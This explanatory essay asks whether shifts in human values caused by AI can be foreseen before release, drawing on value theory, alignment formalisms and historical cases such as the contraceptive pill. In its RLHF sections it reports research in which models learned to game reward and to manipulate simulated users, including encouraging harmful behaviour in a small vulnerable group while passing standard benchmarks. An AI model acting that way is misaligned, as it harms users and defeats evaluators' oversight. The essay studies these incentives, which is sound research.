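# Can AI-Induced Shifts in Human Values Be Anticipated Before Deployment?

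## What is a shift in human values, and what would it mean to anticipate one?

Technologies sometimes change what people think is right, wrong or important, as well as what they can do. Philosophers have claimed that the contraceptive pill changed sexual morality, and AI systems may have similar effects. A value shift is any change in which values people hold, how they rank or understand those values, or who they think matters morally. The term does not imply that the change is good or bad. Anticipating a shift means identifying it as a possibility before it happens, ideally before developers release the system that might cause it.

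One possible shift is that people come to think it careless to make a hard decision without consulting an AI. Medicine offers an early example of how this might happen. Researchers led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University asked more than 1,300 lay people to act as jurors in two hypothetical malpractice suits, one over a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed and the other over a missed lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), just over 56 percent sided with the patient in the brain case when no AI was involved, and half did when an AI had also missed the bleed. The share rose to 72.9 percent when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and the equivalent figure for the lung case was 78.7 percent, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*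 (2026).

These jurors blamed a doctor for overruling an AI that turned out to be right, but they did not yet hold the view that a doctor is at fault for not using AI at all. They judged the doctor without AI only a little more harshly than the doctor whose AI agreed, and they grew more lenient once they learned how often the AI errs. The older attitude persists outside the courtroom. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), an experiment on advice-taking, found that relying on AI still evoked stronger regret than relying on a human adviser.

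Prevalence alone could carry the idea further. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes an experiment by Jaeger, who told some participants that 90 percent of people take a certain precaution and others that 10 percent do. Participants in the 90 percent condition judged skipping the precaution more negligent, by 4.98 points on a 21-point scale. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. If lay people judge AI advice in the same way, going without it may start to look negligent once most people use it, whether or not the advice is good. Use is growing. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) put it at about half of US adults in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that young people "don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT" (Fortune,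 2025), but this is his impression, and his company sells the product.

### Values, preferences, attitudes and norms

A value is something that a person or group holds to be important across many situations, such as honesty, security or independence. This breadth distinguishes it from an attitude, which is a judgement about one particular thing, for example that medical AI is reliable. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, adds that people cite their values to justify what they did.

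A preference is a liking for one option over another, which a person can have without thinking about it. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, build on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that wanting something only raises the question of whether one ought to want it. On their account, values come from answering such questions, and people then share the answers and apply them to new situations.

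A moral norm is a shared rule about what people should or should not do, upheld by others' expectations. Groups enforce their norms through social sanctions and pressure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* explains. A value helps people judge how good a state of affairs is. It may suggest an action, but it does not prescribe one as a norm does.

For example, a patient may like asking a chatbot (a preference), trust what it tells her about her knee (an attitude), believe that people ought to ask it before they agree to surgery (a norm), and care more about safety than about making up her own mind (two values and their order of priority). Any of these can change without the others changing. A survey that finds growing trust in AI has found a change in attitude, and researchers would need further evidence to show a shift in values.

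### Values as personality and values as expectations

Psychologists mostly treat values as part of an individual's personality. Shalom Schwartz's theory, the most widely used, has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. (A later version has 19.) Schwartz takes the list to be the same for everyone. Van de Poel (2022) points out in *Understanding value change* that this means no new values can arise, and only the weight people give each one can change.

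The theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. When one value becomes more important to people, its neighbours tend to become more important too, and its opposites less so. Steinert cites young Europeans after the global financial crisis, who came to care more about security and tradition and less about hedonism. This pattern helps with anticipating shifts, because a well-founded guess about one value supports guesses about several others. But the categories are coarse. If people still cared about independence as much as before, but came to think that a person who follows a chatbot's advice is still deciding independently, a ranking of the ten values might not show the change.

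Sociologists and many philosophers instead locate values in what people expect of one another. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes what a person believes is good from what that person believes others think is good. If all the members of a group believe that the others follow a norm and think everyone ought to follow it, they will probably all follow it, even if every one of them privately dislikes it. Each expects to be punished for breaking it, and nobody knows that the rest dislike it too. Bicchieri calls this pluralistic ignorance. Van de Poel repeats her example of female genital cutting, which is widespread in countries such as Sudan and Djibouti although surveys find low support for it there.

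In a milder example, Prentice and Miller (1993) asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs three of their surveys covering 468 students, summarises their finding that students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were. This misperception was associated with less willingness to act and a greater sense of alienation.

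The same could happen with AI advice. Every radiologist in a hospital might check each scan with an AI because colleagues and juries seem to expect it, while each of them privately trusts a trained eye more. A questionnaire about personal values would find no shift in that hospital, although the working norm had changed. There is some evidence that people misjudge each other's use of AI, in both directions. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students at an elite college believed on average that 65.2 percent of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, when 61.6 percent did. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people underestimated how many others use chatbots to write messages, and thought their own friends and relatives were less likely to do so than the general public. Both findings concern what people think others do, but pluralistic ignorance also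 requires a mistake about what others approve of, which is harder to ask about.

### The forms a shift can take, and how fast it can go

A society can gain a value, or lose or nearly lose one. Van de Poel and Kudina give the example of sustainability, a word coined in 1713 for the replanting of German forests, which became a general moral concern only after a United Nations commission reported on sustainable development in 1987. As an example of loss, Swierstra (2015), a philosopher of technology at Maastricht, observes that people long regarded doing something "unnatural" as clearly harmful, whereas engineers and policymakers are now hardly troubled by it.

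In a re-ranking, people hold the same values but change how much weight they give each one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, people gave health and safety more weight relative to privacy and economic welfare, though part of this shift later reversed.

In reinterpretation, people keep the word for a value but change what they mean by it. When Google released Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, in 2013, the company understood privacy as wearers' control over their own data. This did not help people nearby, who could not tell whether the camera was running. They began to talk about privacy in other terms, such as going unnoticed in a public place. Van de Poel and Kudina count this as a lasting change only to the extent that the new understanding spread beyond Glass. They also admit that some cases are hard to classify. Europe's "right to be forgotten" of 2014, which lets people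 demand the removal of old material about them from the internet, might be a new value, an adapted one, or an old one applied to new circumstances.

Finally, people can change their minds about whose interests matter, coming to include more beings or fewer. Campaigners against slavery and cruelty to animals argued for including more, and someone who comes to believe that a chatbot can be wronged has made the same kind of change.

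Estimates of how quickly values change range from weeks to a century. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede held that cultural values change only over 50 to 100 years or through extreme external events. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another. If either is right, nobody will see an AI-induced shift in a six-month trial.

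Some of the evidence is more favorable to short trials. Steinert describes a study of Turkish youth whose values became more individualistic and competitive between 1989 and 1995, and another in which people who moved from Poland to Britain adapted their values to their new home. In one experiment, psychologists used self-persuasion exercises to make benevolence more important to participants, and the effect lasted up to a month. But after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Finnish students put more weight on security only briefly. And five to six years after the communist regimes fell in Central and Eastern Europe, Schwartz and colleagues found no significant effect on people's values, although Hofstede's exception allows for change after this kind of upheaval.

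Most of the quick changes on record are therefore changes in how people rank their values, and some of them did not last. Expectations may well change faster than Hofstede or Inglehart allowed, because people can notice that their colleagues have started doing something without their own personalities changing.

### Why a moving target matters for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It needs an alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or instructions that developers build a system to serve. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers and then train the model towards the ones people prefer, or they write down principles for it to follow. Both methods set the target at a particular time. If using the system then changes its users' values, a model that keeps to the original target will serve them less and less well. If the model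 instead keeps adjusting to its users, it will look well aligned however much their values have changed, because it is judged by their current values. This is even more worrying if the system has an influence incentive, meaning that it can gain reward by changing what its users want.

### Hard impacts, soft impacts and the Collingridge dilemma

Governments have tried for decades to anticipate what technologies will do. This practice, called technology assessment, usually compares costs and benefits to help policymakers decide whether to promote, regulate, modify or ban something. Swierstra argues that assessors won authority for this work by limiting what they looked at. An impact counts as "hard" if somebody can quantify it, nearly everyone agrees that it is a harm, and the technology directly causes it, as is clearly the case with poisoning and explosions.

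"Soft" impacts fail at least one test. Swierstra's oldest example is Plato's complaint that the alphabet would destroy true knowledge. No one can quantify that effect, people disagree about whether the new way of knowing is worse or just different, and readers and writers help cause the change through how they use the alphabet. Policymakers and companies tend to dismiss such effects as too vague, so nobody is accountable for them, and Swierstra calls them orphans. He does not endorse the distinction between hard and soft impacts, which he sees as largely a rhetorical device that powerful parties use to settle what they will answer for. He also thinks the line moves over time. Hardly anyone used to notice sustainability, for example, but it now counts as a hard criterion.

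Value shifts are soft impacts almost by definition. In medical AI, a missed tumour is a hard impact, while a growing belief that unaided judgement is careless is a soft one. But that belief can have countable effects, such as verdicts or the extra scans that Bernstein fears doctors will order to protect themselves. A method for anticipating value shifts can look for such effects, so the softness of these shifts is not a reason to avoid trying.

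Timing is a separate difficulty. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to know. By the time the effects are plain, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended flexible designs and small steps, so that mistakes would show early and do little harm. Van de Poel likewise thinks designers should monitor consequences and keep technologies adjustable, while still anticipating as much as they can. With value shifts, people may also be content with their new values by the time they discover the change, whereas people who discover late that a factory has polluted a river generally still want it clean.

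### Four things a method could deliver before release

"Anticipate" can refer to claims of very different strength. Forecasting a shift means stating its direction, size or probability, while detecting one means measuring it after it has begun. Before release, a method might show that a shift is possible, which way it would go, how large it would be, and when it would happen. The table gives an example of each claim for AI advice, using invented numbers.

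| What the method delivers | Example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People could come to blame doctors who do not consult an AI. | Very little: the absence of a shift so far does not refute it. |
| Direction | Such blame will increase. | Blame stays level or falls. |
| Size | The share of jurors who blame such a doctor will rise by 15 to 25 percentage points. | The rise is clearly smaller or larger. |
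| Date | The rise will come by 2030. | 2030 passes without it. |

The claim that a shift in values could happen is easy to make and hard to refute, but it can still be useful. If telling jurors an AI's error rate might make them fairer to doctors, a hospital or a court can arrange it without stronger evidence, because it costs almost nothing. But a developer considering whether to delay a product for a year would want to know at least the direction and rough size of the shift.

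The date of a shift will probably be the hardest thing to predict. Van de Poel, following the sociologist Raymond Boudon, argues that no general laws govern value change. Researchers can find recurring mechanisms, such as people taking their cue from what most others do, but they cannot assume that a mechanism from one case will operate in the next, or that it will operate alone. Even a good experiment, such as the mock trials, supports only part of a forecast. The trials make a shift towards blaming doctors who work without AI more plausible, and together with Jaeger's result they suggest the direction of change if AI use keeps growing. However, they measured the size of a related effect, the blame for contradicting an AI, and they don't indicate when the shift would happen.

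## How can an AI system change the values it is meant to serve?

A value shift is easier to forecast if its cause is known, and one possible cause is the way developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a system using people's comparisons of answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they fit a "reward model" to the comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, reports that developers now often add synthetic data generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

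In the standard set-up, the reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) writes this as r: X × Y → ℝ, where X is the set of prompts and Y the set of answers. The formula has no term for the person judging the answer, so it cannot represent changes in that person. This matters little when a paid rater compares two answers and never uses the assistant again, but it matters when the same people keep using the system and their later reactions become its reward. The system then has an influence incentive, because it earns the same reward for changing people's preferences to suit its answers as for satisfying the preferences they already had.

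Some companies already train models on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a Llama model partly to attract heart emojis, which users attach to about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages. The researchers chose the heart partly because it correlated with users coming back. A ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day came with 8 percent higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the baseline. Too much weight on hearts also led the model to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users' values need not have changed in that test, but the model had learned an easy way to get approval without being more useful.

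*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on Pinterest's recommender system, defines the ideal objective over a user's whole future path through the site, and that path depends on how the user responds to each recommendation. Such an objective does not distinguish between a user who stays because the recommendations suit her and one whose tastes have moved towards whatever the system recommends.

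### A two-period example

Suppose a task comes up once in each of two periods, and each time an assistant can either do it for the user or leave it to her. In this example, which uses invented numbers, she initially rates doing the task herself at 6 per period and having it done for her at 4. If the assistant does it in the first period, her ratings change to 3 for doing it herself and 9 for having it done for her. We call this first delegation the nudge.

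| Path | Ratings given at the time | By her original values | By her later values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant does the task both times | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| She does it herself both times | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

An assistant that maximises the ratings she gives at the time will choose the nudge, because its ratings total 13 rather than 12. The nudge gets a lower rating in the first period, but the second period's rating more than makes up for it. The nudge is clearly the worse path by the values she started with.

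The developer could not detect a shift from a satisfaction survey taken afterwards, because the user would be satisfied whether or not her values had changed. With changed values, she would sincerely score what happened at 18 and the alternative at 6, while a user whom the assistant had left alone would score her own path at 12 and the other at 8. To detect the shift, someone would have to ask her to rate the two options before the first period and again later.

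The sums assume that a 9 after the change is worth as much as a 9 before it, which is disputable. They also don't show whether the nudge was wrong. With the same numbers, the assistant may have freed her from a pointless habit if the task is formatting a spreadsheet, but most people would be alarmed if the task is deciding how to vote.

### Eight definitions of alignment

The example is a small case of a framework that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replaced the single reward function with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive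 state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action *a* can change the person's cognitive state (from θ to θ′) as well as the state of the world (from s to s′). They called the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In the two-period example, θ has two possible settings.

They defined a system as influencing someone if her θ develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for that objective has this effect. Since θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, a chatbot that cheers someone up for an afternoon has influenced her even if her values stay the same.

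The framework lets us ask whose evaluation an aligned system should maximise, and Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers. The table applies these answers to the two paths above, assuming her values would not have changed without the assistant.

| Definition | What the system maximises | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, scored by the values held at that moment | Nudge (13 to 12) | Pays for influence that raises later ratings |
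| Final reward | The whole path, scored by the values held at the end | Nudge (18 to 12) | Ignores every earlier view |
| Initial reward | The whole path, scored by the values held at the start | No nudge (12 to 8) | Can lock those values in |
| Natural shifts reward | The path, scored by the values she would have had without the system | No nudge (12 to 8) | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
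| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only on paths that leave her values' course unchanged | No nudge | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present moment only | No nudge (6 to 4) | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | The path, scored by one set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
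| ParetoUD | Only what every set of values rates at least as highly as inaction | No nudge (8 is below 12) | Often permits only inaction |

Current methods resemble the riskier entries. Recommenders that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argued that standard RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

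Five of the eight definitions leave the user alone in this example, but they fail in other cases. If she had initially preferred to delegate the task, an assistant following initial reward would have kept doing it for her even if she later wanted it back. Following initial reward can also push people away from the values it is supposed to protect. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the assistant encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life. ParetoUD avoids such results by requiring all of a person's possible selves to agree, but this would also prevent a system from getting a bored pupil to love reading if the pupil's present self preferred to be left in peace.

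Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight definitions either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be of much use. They showed this with counterexamples in toy problems where the system already knows everyone's values and how they change. They did not prove that no other definition could do better, but poor measurement is unlikely to be the source of the difficulty, because it remained when they assumed perfect measurement.

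### Would a shorter or longer view help?

Myopic reward is attractive because the nudge increases total reward only over more than one period. Over one period, the total is 4 with the nudge and 6 without it. Over two periods, the nudge raises the total by one point, and over ten it raises it from 60 to 85. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result for cases where a person has two possible sets of values and the change between them is irreversible. If the average rating after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will have an incentive to influence the person once it plans far enough ahead.

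But short horizons can also encourage some kinds of influence. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and reduces trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. *Position* (2026), which calls for assistants that serve long-term well-being, similarly attributes excessive validation and default compliance to short-horizon preference signals.

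Recent training experiments suggest that judging an assistant over a longer period is not enough by itself to stop it from gaming its reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a model on conversations with a simulated patient in which the model replied up to four times. It still exploited the reward model with some of the tricks it had learned from single replies, such as stacking several questions together. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a more informative reward model, which predicts several user behaviours over several lengths of time so that developers can see which ones the assistant is gaming and penalise it. This makes some manipulation easier to notice, but a lasting change in what users want could escape notice by improving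 all the behaviours together.

### From fixed preferences to trajectories

Some work from 2026 allows users to learn what they prefer but still assumes that the underlying preferences are fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, considers someone who is still finding out which films she likes, but it assumes that she has a true reward function to discover. That assumption fits tastes in film better than it fits the delegating user, who had no hidden true rating for the assistant to uncover.

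*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a generator that developers repeatedly retrain on people's preferences, while its outputs change those preferences. It describes joint equilibria, where the outputs and preferences both stop changing even as retraining continues. A developer who looked only at approval at that point would see a stable, popular product, but not how much people's preferences had changed along the way.

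*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes furthest in treating the change itself as the thing to control. It objects that ParetoUD will often recommend doing nothing, and that influence is unavoidable and not always bad. It divides preferences into four layers (short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity, and values), which helps with the problem that θ lumps everything together. It also separates what the AI does from how its designers present it, since a default setting can change people as much as an answer can. It proposes that the system improve the user's well-being under five constraints: the system should not set her layers of preference against each other, she should endorse the path when she looks back on it, the system's influence should stay within limits, it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure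 what she wants.

The limit on influence compares her expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Σₜ d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ B

Here *d* measures distance and *B* limits the total influence over time. A second limit caps the shift at any one step. The baseline could be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor in the case of a teaching system, which would give the reluctant reader a chance to develop an interest in reading.

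The nudge passes the endorsement test because Kanwal and Tran evaluate the path using the person's final preferences, as the survey did. It also passes the test of factual accuracy if the assistant told her nothing false. The budget could still rule it out. Her two ratings move by 3 and 5 points, so if *d* adds up the differences, she has moved 8 points by the second period, which a budget of 7 would forbid and a budget of 9 would allow. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the budget, the distance measure, the baseline or even how to divide θ into layers, and they ran no experiments. To enforce the budget before release, a developer would also need to predict her preferences with and without the system.

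### Deliberate persuasion, learned influence and side effects

The user's preference for delegation in the example could have arisen in three ways. A company might have set out to make her dependent on its product. The assistant might have learned in training that early delegation leads to better ratings. Or she might have changed simply because the assistant was convenient, even though nobody intended the change and training didn't reward it.

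One way an AI system can change people's values is deliberate persuasion, which takes no new theory to explain. Advertisers, political campaigns, teachers and therapists all try to influence people, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a developer can reward a system for the influence the developer wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites some of the good evidence that AI can be persuasive. Deliberate persuasion is fairly easy to test for. Evaluators can instruct a model to change people's minds and measure how well it does, and an auditor with access can read the instructions and the training objective. But a business that builds on the model may write the instructions after release, in which case earlier tests can show only what the model could do.

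Learned influence is harder to find because nobody asked for it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) was early to point out that an incentive can exist without a system acting on it. In its small test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next move, so an agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should not cooperate, and the baseline agents did not. When the researchers added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, many agents cooperated, although the reward had not changed. In a toy news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift faster and further. Reading the objective is therefore not enough to rule out learned influence,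 because the training procedure also matters.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models learn to manipulate users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In another, only 2 percent of users would reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the model learned to encourage those users while treating the rest properly. When the researchers filtered out harmful training examples, the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

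These results come from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues call the smoking set-up unrealistic. The therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, so the model exploited wishes that users already had and did not need to create new ones. Still, the models quickly learned to influence users when training rewarded it. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed no difference at all for the model that targeted 2 percent of users. Detecting the learned behavior requires conversations like the ones in training, which outside evaluators usually do not have.

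It is less clear whether approval from real users rewards an AI for influencing them. Sharma and colleagues examined the ratings that Claude users gave to their conversations. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But ratings were well below average when a user seemed to have acted on the AI's words or adopted its value judgements, and these users often expressed regret. The researchers also tested a preference model of the kind that Anthropic uses in training, on 360 prompts written to invite answers that carried these risks. Selecting answers by the model's scores made risky answers neither much more nor much less common. Developers' other training goals may therefore offset the incentive in raw ratings, although the preference model did not reliably discourage risky answers.

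Even if a developer removes every incentive for a system to change people's preferences, the system may still change them as a side effect, as Krueger and colleagues noted. For example, an assistant could hold users to their past values just by relying on an old record of them. Tomašev and colleagues model this possibility for whole populations. Testing the model alone will not find this kind of shift, because the model's behaviour may be neither faulty nor strategic. A trial with people might find it if the change happens within one person and soon enough to appear during the trial, as it does for the delegating user.

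Some side effects appear only across a group. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the group's work less diverse, which no one could have seen by studying one writer at a time. Changes in norms also occur at the group level. A radiology model would give the same readings in a hospital that respects unaided judgement as in one that treats it as negligence, so a developer could not learn from testing the model which kind of hospital it will help to create.

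## What do past technologies show about how morals change?

Historical case analysis examines whether and how morals changed when earlier technologies were adopted in places such as hospitals, homes and farms. A researcher chooses cases in which a technology seems to have changed a society's morals, traces how it led to the new norm, and identifies the mechanisms responsible. The researcher then asks whether the same mechanisms would operate for a new technology. This prediction depends on getting the history right.

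For tracing how a technology changed morals, Van de Poel recommends explaining a particular change in a particular country, such as the pill's effect on Dutch sexual morality, rather than anything as broad as "social change". He also recommends explaining the change through individuals' actions. A technology changes the situation people face, they respond for reasons that make sense to them, and their responses add up to a new norm, possibly one that nobody intended.

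### The pill in the Netherlands

Swierstra called the contraceptive pill a motor of moral change but warned against overstating its role. In the usual account, the pill removed the risk of pregnancy, so more people had sex outside marriage and the old morality gave way. Swierstra noted, however, that many Dutch people kept their traditional views and that others might have dropped them anyway.

Van de Poel points out that condoms had made casual sex possible since the Middle Ages, yet traditional sexual morality had persisted. The pill must therefore have done more than lower the risk of pregnancy.

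Part of the answer is that Dutch values were already changing when the pill went on sale in 1963 (some Dutch sources say 1962). Traditional morality was still the public norm, but according to the sociologist Evert Ketting, on whom van de Poel relies, individuals had begun to change their minds in private. The public norm was strong enough that the manufacturer, Organon, developed the pill in some secrecy and had monasteries pack and distribute it, as NIDI, a Dutch demographic institute, recounts. Religious people had private doubts too. *Contraception and Catholicism in the Twentieth Century* cites the historian Alana Harris, who argues that scholars have underestimated how often Catholics quietly disregarded their church's teaching on contraception before the 1960s. In 1963 a Dutch Catholic bishop, Bekkers, said on television that birth control was a matter for one's own conscience.

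Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones often failed, and they did not want to contribute to abortions. The pill was far more reliable. Pharmaceutisch Weekblad's *Anticonceptie een farmaceutische revolutie* quotes a Dutch medical journal that in 1965 put the reliability of one version, taken carefully, at very close to 100 percent. A doctor who disapproved of casual sex could now prescribe a contraceptive to prevent abortions. According to *Orale contraceptie*, a 1980 editorial in a Dutch family doctors' journal, sexual reform societies had handled most birth control matters until the pill led healthy women to visit their doctors and ask about it.

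The pill was also less taboo than the condom, because women took it every day, whether or not they were having sex, and could take it for medical reasons. By 1976, 40 percent of Dutch women used it. Van de Poel thinks it unlikely that all of them wanted a looser sexual morality, and argues that the pill would have changed much less if only those who did had taken it.

In 1960, researchers could have learned how well the pill prevented pregnancy by studying the pill itself, but its moral effect also depended on people's private views and doctors' worries. They could have learned much of this through interviews and surveys before the pill went on sale.

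There is good evidence that doctors influenced whether the pill changed women's lives. *Religious Barriers to Birth Control Access* (Marie and Zwiers, 2023) used Dutch administrative records to study what happened after the Netherlands opened the pill to minors in 1970. Young women from less conservative areas became more likely to delay marriage and children, and in the long run they got more education. These effects were large, but they disappeared where a higher share of family doctors and pharmacists opposed the pill on religious grounds. The study measured births, marriages and education, not values, but it shows that the pill's effects depended on who controlled access to it.

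In Belgium, which banned the distribution of contraceptives, the pill went on sale in 1965 as a remedy for menstrual problems, and many family doctors refused to prescribe it, according to Canon van Vlaanderen's *The Pill*. Irish women also took it as a "cycle regulator". *The Contraceptive Pill in Ireland c.1964–79* quotes the campaigner Frank Crummey, who said in 1979 that if the 70,000 Irish women on the pill were all using it for that purpose, "we must have the unhealthiest women in the world". The medical label let women use contraception without openly challenging the norm against it, so the number of users would have been a poor measure of how far Irish public morality had moved.

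Van de Poel reports that the Dutch abortion rate hardly changed, although doctors had hoped the pill would lower it. He cites Ketting's explanation that the pill made accidental pregnancies rarer but also led people to see pregnancy as something to plan, so they accepted accidents less readily. Previously, only highly undesirable pregnancies had led to abortion, but now merely unintended ones increasingly did. To use invented numbers, if women had ended 10 percent of 1,000 accidental pregnancies a year, there would have been 100 abortions. If the pill cut accidental pregnancies to 400 and women then ended 25 percent of them, there would still be 100, so the total would not show how much behaviour and values had changed.

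The facts of this well-studied case are still not entirely certain. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) write in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that the pill reduced the number of abortions in many countries. They cite the same article by Ketting that van de Poel cites elsewhere for the flat Dutch rate. Both claims may be true, but the figures need checking before anyone bases a general mechanism on the offsetting effects.

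### Not knowing which rule applies

Swierstra and his colleagues describe moral change as a disturbance of routine. People mostly follow moral rules without thinking about them, until a technology disrupts the rules and people start to argue about them. They may then settle into a new routine. Nickel and colleagues object that this does not explain why some changes cause turmoil and others don't. People can change routines with little trouble, as when someone moves from the country to the city. A technology can also disturb people before anyone has used it, as a chip for selecting a child's characteristics might.

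Nickel and colleagues explain moral change through moral uncertainty, in which people do not know which values or norms apply to their situation, or how to apply them. In their account, this uncertainty is distressing, so people try to resolve it through moral inquiry, which can end in a new rule or concept that the group accepts.

They illustrate this with the history of brain death. From the early 1950s, a mechanical ventilator could keep a patient's heart beating even when the brain showed no activity. Doctors did not know how to describe such patients or what they owed them. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of comatose patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthesiologists turned to Pope Pius XII, who replied that defining death was a job for doctors. One American newspaper took this to mean that doctors could do everything possible to keep a patient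 alive, while another took it to mean that they could withdraw treatment.

Surgeons transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954 and a heart in 1967, so they needed to know when a donor was dead. Participants at a 1966 symposium could not agree on whether to redefine death. In 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee published criteria for death that doctors soon widely accepted, though critics complained that the needs of transplant surgery had influenced the criteria too much. The rule that surgeons may take organs only from the dead did not change, but doctors now counted as dead some patients they would once have called alive.

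In the late 1970s, the home pregnancy test let a woman find out alone whether she was pregnant and decide what to do before telling anyone. Previously, she had to go to a doctor for a blood test if she wanted medical confirmation. Health officials, advice books and women's magazines linked the test's users with promiscuity, and many women travelled to another town to buy one. As the movement for reproductive rights succeeded, people came to see women who bought the test as taking charge of their own bodies.

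The contraceptive pill made different people uncertain about different things, which Nickel and colleagues call differential disruption. When it arrived, staff and students at a Californian university wondered whether the campus health service should supply it. Some doctors argued that it was not a medical treatment, because women took it for social reasons. Many Black American women distrusted birth control programmes because of slavery and coercive clinics, but some also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. A study that treated "the public" as a single group would have missed most of these differences.

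Moral uncertainty could serve as a warning sign, since researchers can interview people about what puzzles them, but it tends to show up late. In all three of these cases, Nickel and colleagues find that the record of uncertainty begins well after the technology's introduction, by up to several years. Some of that delay may come from the archives, because people can be puzzled for a long time before anyone writes it down. Interviews during a trial might detect this uncertainty sooner, but only if the participants faced real decisions.

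### Duels, meat and ploughs

Most of these cases come from medicine, which is a narrow base for conclusions about technology in general. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) therefore covers duelling, meat and farming alongside the contraceptive pill.

British gentlemen used to defend their honour by duelling with swords, which few people outside the aristocracy owned or could use well. In the eighteenth century they increasingly switched to pistols, which needed less skill. Deaths fell, partly because early pistols were inaccurate. Hopster and colleagues suggest that pistols also let businessmen and tradesmen fight duels, and that duelling lost its value to aristocrats once it no longer set them apart. If so, pistols helped end the practice, which had died out in Britain by the mid-nineteenth century.

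The account may be wrong. The historian Robert Shoemaker examined London duels from 1660 to 1724 and from 1775 to 1800 and found that the great majority of duellists in both periods were gentlemen, although the share of others rose. He thinks duelling declined because gentlemen came to value self-control and could defend their reputations in court or in the newspapers. Hopster and colleagues report this disagreement but keep their own explanation.

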